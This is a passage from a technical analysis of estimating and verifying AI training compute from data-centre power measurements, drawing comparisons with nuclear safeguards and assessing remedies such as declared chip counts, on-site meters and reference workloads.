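In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The model produces these attempts by generating text, just as it does when answering users, so a chip can spend much of a training run doing inference.

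A rough count shows how large this share can be. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes about two of the roughly six operations per parameter needed to train on it. If the developer trained once on every token the model generated, generation would account for a quarter of the operations:

2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25%

If the developer kept only one attempt in ten for training, and all the attempts were equally long, the share would be

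20 ÷ (20 + 6) ≈ 77%

Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, so its share of the time could be higher still.

While the model generates its attempts, the load pattern would probably resemble that of serving users, because attempts differ in length, so chips finish at different times, and the chips do not need to exchange updates after every token. The usual training rhythm would return when the developer updated the model. If one group of chips generated text while another trained on it, the rhythm would continue throughout but would come from only some of the site's chips.

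A classifier that judged each chip separately could correctly label most of them as doing inference and still miss that they were all part of one training run. To link the chips to the run, an inspector would need to know where the generated text went, which power readings don't show. The inspector would also need a rule on whether generating that text counts towards a limit on training compute.

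Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their runs. The closest examples mixed training with 2 to 20 times as much inference, which they treated as a way to disguise training. An ordinary reinforcement learning run could produce a similar mixture without any attempt to disguise training.

A steady load through the night might suggest that a site is training a model, since people send fewer requests at night and a developer can generate training data around the clock. It would not prove this, because companies can also fill quiet hours with other inference, such as processing large collections of documents.

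## When the same emissions fit many amounts of training

An observer who has measured a data centre's electricity use still has to work out how many operations it performed and how many of those were for training. Inspectors who count neutrons have a similar inverse problem, but they have more measurements and work with constants that nobody can change.

### Counting the unknowns

Ensslin and colleagues list seven properties that can affect a neutron measurement and may be unknown. The inspector wants to know one of them, the fission rate. The others include further fissions inside the item, single neutrons from alpha particles, and variations in how well the detector works. Designers and analysts deal with four of the seven through calibration and simplifying assumptions, which leaves three unknowns to solve for using the three count rates from a multiplicity counter.

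From outside a data centre, the observer has one figure and at least five unknowns.

| | Can of plutonium | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Rates of single neutrons, pairs and triples | Electricity use |
| Unknowns | Fission rate, multiplication, single-neutron ratio | Overhead, chip type, number format, utilisation, training share |
| Conversion factor | Fissions per second per gram, fixed by nature | Operations per joule, which engineers raise with new chips |
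| Evidence for the conversion | Gamma rays identify the isotopes | No outside measurement identifies the chips |
| Calibration | Sources and samples with known properties | No certified reference data centres |

Kimpson and colleagues show that if the energy per operation can vary freely within its limits, a detailed record of power over time gives no more information about the total number of operations than the total energy does. The record becomes more useful if the observer knows how quickly the chips' power draw can change or what schedule the owner has promised to follow.

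### How the errors combine

The unknowns multiply together:

C = E × e × p × u × s ÷ k

Here C is training compute and E is the site's energy use. The chip's peak operations per joule are e, p adjusts them for number format, u is utilisation, s is the share of the work that is training, and k is the combined overhead of the site and its servers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln C = ln E + ln e + ln p + ln u + ln s − ln k

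Errors in the logarithms then add like ordinary errors. The table uses ranges from the earlier 100 MW example, plus an illustrative range for the training share. The last column shows how far the middle of each range is from either end.

| Unknown | Range | Possible error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 2.09 to 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Chip type | A100 to B200 | 1.47 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 1.41 |
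| Utilisation | 28% to 44% | 1.25 |
| Training share | 25% to 100% | 2.00 |

For 100 MW over 90 days, the middle values give 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If w₁ to w₅ are the factors in the last column, the combined factor w is

ln w = √[(ln w₁)² + … + (ln w₅)²] if the errors are independent  
ln w = ln w₁ + … + ln w₅ if they all lean the same way

If the errors are independent, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2.5, which gives a range from 5.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all the errors are in the same direction, the factor is 5.8 and the range is from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP lies inside both ranges. The training share contributes about 60 per cent of the sum of squares, so better information about the other four unknowns would help less than one might expect.

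Errors at a real site could easily all be in the same direction. A new data centre is likely to have efficient chips, low overhead and software that uses short number formats, all of which raise the number of operations per joule. If an analyst assumed average values for these three factors, each assumption would make the estimate of training compute too low.

Kimpson and colleagues found that extreme values can occur together in practice. They ran matrix multiplications on an A100 with 60 combinations of number format, data type and memory location. Changing only the format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, changing the data altered it by 1.88, and changing the location altered it by 1.04. If these effects combined like independent errors, the highest energy per operation would be about 15 times the lowest. It was actually 24.8 times the lowest, close to the product of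 the three factors. The lowest was 0.786 picojoules, for 8-bit calculations on zeros, and the highest was 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit calculations on the most demanding data. Few developers would train at either extreme, but the experiment shows that an inspector can't rely on such effects cancelling out.

### Why the upper bound survives

Most of the unknowns have a natural limit in one direction. Overhead cannot be less than 1, and neither utilisation nor the training share can exceed 100 per cent. Setting all of them to these limits leaves

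training compute ≤ site energy × best known operations per joule

The B200 performs 4.5 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule at its rated speed and power. At that rate, 100 MW could support at most 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. To calculate this limit, the observer doesn't need to know which chips the site has or what they are doing, as long as none is more efficient than the B200 and training uses numbers of at least 8 bits.

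This bound is too loose to clear a large site, but it can clear a small one. The next table shows the average power use below which the bound rules out each amount of training.

| Training compute | Average power that rules it out over 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Below 29 kW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Below 290 kW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Below 2.9 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Below 29 MW |

A chip twice as efficient would halve these figures. US analysts' estimated limits on Soviet uranium failed in the same way once centrifuges replaced diffusion, although that gain in efficiency was far larger than the roughly twofold gain between the A100 and the B200. The observer must also count all the electricity, including any generated on site.

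No similar limit keeps the lower bound above zero. A site may only be serving users or running scientific simulations, so its training compute could be zero. A factor of 2.5 either way no longer describes the uncertainty, because zero is not within any fixed factor of the estimate. The earlier range excluded zero only because it assumed that at least a quarter of the work was training.

A neutron counter doesn't usually have this problem. If it registers more neutron pairs than chance can explain, something in the can is undergoing fission, though the inspector may still have to rule out curium or californium as the source.

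If the owner declares some of the work, an inspector can also try to limit what remains. Kimpson and colleagues calculated such a limit for an A100, assuming that the inspector trusts the power meter and has confirmed that the declared work ran with 16-bit numbers. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. Their measurements imply that undeclared work, as a multiple of the same capacity, cannot exceed the smaller of

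2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first limit comes from energy. More declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it needed, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty in the chip's background power. The second limit is the chip's spare time, doubled because the chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two limits are equal when h is about 0.42. At that point, undeclared work could be as much as 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

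That figure may be too pessimistic, because it assumes every unknown takes its worst value at once. In a test on real hardware, undeclared work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity could fit the same energy reading as honest work. The true limit for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

### Precise answers from assumed values

An analyst can always get a single answer from one measurement by assuming values for the five unknowns. That answer may look precise because the meter is precise. All four explanations below fit the same reading of 100 MW for 90 days, with the overheads from the earlier example.

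| Chips | Number format | Utilisation | Training share | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 8-bit | 44% | 100% | 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| H100 | 8-bit | 40% | 100% | 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| A100 | 16-bit | 28% | 25% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H100 | 8-bit | 40% | 0% | 0 |

If the meter is accurate to 1 per cent, an analyst who believes the second explanation might report 4.20 × 10²⁶ FLOP, plus or minus 0.04 × 10²⁶. That margin would cover the error in the energy measurement but leave out nearly all the uncertainty about how much training took place.

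Nuclear inspectors can make the same mistake with a coincidence counter, because they have to assume a value for one of their three unknowns. Ensslin and colleagues warn, "If the assumed information is incorrect, large errors can occur." The *System Selection Guide* from Mirion, which makes these instruments, gives a similar warning about impure material. Inspectors can check the assumption by counting triples, but an outside observer of a data centre has no equivalent way to check an assumed utilisation.

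The ranges are also assumptions. The 28 to 44 per cent utilisation used above came from tests on six chips with sensible settings. Baker and colleagues cite utilisation from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent across different workloads, hardware and software. With that wider range, utilisation alone would add uncertainty of a factor of about nine either way, or somewhat less after allowing for the fact that poorly used chips draw less power.

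Knowing the model's size would not fully solve this problem. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* calls parameter count an incomplete guide to the computation behind a server's power use. Different model designs need different numbers of operations per parameter, and how developers divide a model among chips affects both efficiency and where in the cluster power is used.

Analysts can test how much an estimate depends on each assumption by changing one assumption at a time. If a change moves the estimate across a legal threshold and the new estimate still fits the reading, analysts cannot tell from the reading alone whether the training exceeded the threshold.

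### A test applied to 500 sites

Instead of estimating how much training each site is doing, an observer might test only whether it is doing any. If few of the sites are training, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Suppose an observer could put a suitable power meter at every one and use the training detector from Kimpson and colleagues, with its simulated detection rate of 96 per cent and false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute recording. If n of the 500 sites are training, the share of alarms that are correct is

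0.96n ÷ [0.96n + 0.01(500 − n)]

The researchers also combined evidence from successive recordings over a day, which reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent per site and caught 87 per cent of the runs that were hardest to detect. The table uses both results.

| Sites training | Correct alarms, one recording | False alarms, one recording | Share correct | Share correct after a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
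| 1 | 0.96 | 5.0 | 16% | 64% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 66% | 95% |
| 50 | 48 | 4.5 | 91% | 99% |

If only one site is training, about five out of six alarms from a single round of recordings are false. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so treating each recording separately would produce around 1,400 false alarms daily. Combining the recordings is much better, but the calculation assumes that a false alarm in one period does not make another more likely at the same site.

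That assumption fails if a site has a harmless load with a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their detector responds to any repeating schedule, whatever its cause. Large-batch document processing, a control system or a program that sends requests at fixed intervals can produce one. On a single A100, the chip's power management added a cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. If 5 per cent of the 500 sites had such a load, 25 of them could keep setting off alarms however long the observer watched.

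Some alarms that correctly detect training would also be of little use. An agreement might allow small training runs or adjustments to existing models, and these can produce the same kind of rhythm as a forbidden run. The inspector would then have to estimate the run's size from energy use, with all the unknowns described above.

### Runs split across sites or months

A training run can use several sites, so it can exceed the upper bound for any one of them. According to the earlier table, a 20 MW site is too small to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, but two such sites together could reach it. An observer who cannot tell which sites are working together has to add up the energy they all use. For 500 sites at 10 MW each, the bound over 90 days is about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 100 times the highest threshold in the treaty proposals.

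Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to divide a training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Microsoft plans a network for training across distant regions. The article also describes how a developer could divide a 10 GW run among 23 American sites of 300 to 800 MW, next to power plants with spare capacity. About 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the sites.

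Each site would process its share of the data for about five seconds, then exchange updates with the others in less than a quarter of a second. The run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres and at most 5 per cent to the training time.

All 23 sites would be large enough to see from space, but their total electricity use would look the same whether they trained one model together or each trained a separate model with about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The fibre connections might provide better evidence, since each would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. A smaller model would need less capacity because the sites would have less data to exchange. Epoch AI expects most companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get enough power,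 since dividing a run makes it less reliable and harder to manage.

A developer can also spread a run over time. With the same overheads as before, a 10 MW site running H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about seven months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector who assessed each month's measurements separately would never see a violation.

The IAEA plans for a similar problem, called protracted diversion, in which someone repeatedly removes small amounts of material that add up to a significant quantity. To detect it, the agency compares a plant's records of material coming in and going out with the stock that remains. Training leaves no such stock, so an inspector would have to keep a running total from the start.

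Small gaps in that total matter at a large site. One per cent of the electricity at a 100 MW site is 1 MW, which could support up to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year by the upper-bound calculation, or more typically 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. An error of 1 per cent can therefore hide a regulated amount of training, just as it can hide a significant quantity of plutonium in an 800 kg store.

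### What each remedy removes

Inspectors could get more information from the owner, from equipment inside the site, or from chip manufacturers. The table shows which unknown each source would remove from the 100 MW example, and how much error would remain if its information were perfect.

| Remedy | Unknown it removes | Error left if independent | Error left if all lean one way | Nuclear counterpart |
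|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5 | 5.8 | – |
| Declared chip counts | Chip type | 2.3 | 3.9 | Declared inventories and item counting |
| Meters at the chips | Overhead | 2.4 | 5.2 | Inspectors' instruments and seals |
| Reference workloads | Number format and utilisation | 2.2 | 3.2 | Calibration with known samples |
| All three | All except training share | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Chip production totals | None at a single site | 2.5 | 5.8 | Accounting for a country's uranium |

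**Declared chip counts** let the inspector calculate the site's maximum computing speed. If the owner of the 100 MW site truthfully declares 68,400 H100s, those chips can do at most 1.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 8 bits. The energy bound, which had to allow for better chips, was more than three times as high. Baker and colleagues consider chips easier to account for than electricity because far fewer other activities use them.

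Inspectors would have to check the declaration. The IAEA requires states to describe the layout and equipment of their nuclear plants, and its inspectors count items and measure some of them. In an example for one type of fresh fuel inspection, the agency uses a 50 per cent chance of detecting a gross defect. If 5 per cent of the racks in a large data centre contained different chips from those declared, inspectors would need to open 14 racks at random for a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one such rack, and 45 for a 90 per cent chance.

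**Meters on site** can separate the electricity used by the chips from that used by cooling and other overhead. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, though less precisely than a sensor on every chip. Overhead is the smallest source of error in the example, so the meters may be most useful for replacing an estimate of the site's capacity with its actual consumption, and for showing how many hours each server was active.

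Inspectors could then compare those hours with the declared work:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The inspector has to assume high utilisation, or an efficient owner could do extra work without declaring it. But that assumption can make an honest owner look guilty. Suppose all 68,400 chips spent the 90 days on declared training at 35 per cent utilisation, and the inspector assumed 44 per cent. About a fifth of the chip-hours would appear to be missing, enough for roughly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate the best utilisation achievable in practice and help owners to reach it.

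They also recommend that inspectors read instruments on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors already do. Someone would still have to check for hidden cables and generators that bypass the meters.

**Reference workloads** serve the same purpose as the known samples that inspectors use to calibrate a neutron counter. The inspector runs the declared program on trusted chips of the same type and measures how much energy it needs. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how this measurement and further information would reduce the amount of undeclared work consistent with an A100's energy reading.

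| What the inspector knows, cumulatively | Upper limit on undeclared work, as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work resembles one of two tested AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The limit drops from 1.16 to 0.34 only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and therefore its energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method that inspectors could use today to find the clock speed, and without one the limit stays at about 1. The reference chips must also match the chips being inspected. Three other A100s gave results within 2 to 3 per cent of the first, but in an illustrative case, a larger mismatch, such as might occur between manufacturers,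 would raise the limit from 0.34 to 0.54. The next drop, to 0.071, depends on an assumption about what the owner would want to run, which a power meter cannot confirm. The researchers tested only one model of chip and do not offer a limit for a whole data centre.

A reference recording can also help an inspector recognise undeclared training without estimating its size. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current supplied to a GPU and modelled its pattern during permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short periods that contained prohibited training and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

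One alarm is too few to measure the rate well, and the data are consistent with anything from one alarm every hour and a half to one every two weeks. At the observed rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine them. The method also fails without warning if the owner runs training during the reference recording. An inspector who calibrated a neutron counter with a mislabelled sample would have the same problem.

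Reference runs could also help determine the training share. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chip's measurements might narrow its activity to a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if it was training and another if it was serving users. The owner would then have to produce the results of one of those options for inspectors to check, since the power reading alone doesn't show which one is correct.

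**Chip production totals** don't improve the estimate for any one site, but they can put an upper limit on the computing available to all sites together, including hidden sites and sites that share a training run. The nuclear counterpart, accounting for all the uranium in a country, gave no useful limit on Soviet weapons production.

Current chip totals are also imprecise. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, about a million chips may be unaccounted for. If all of them were H100s, they would draw about 1.3 GW, which is hard to hide in one place but could be spread across only 130 sites of 10 MW each. Governments that tracked every new chip would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began.
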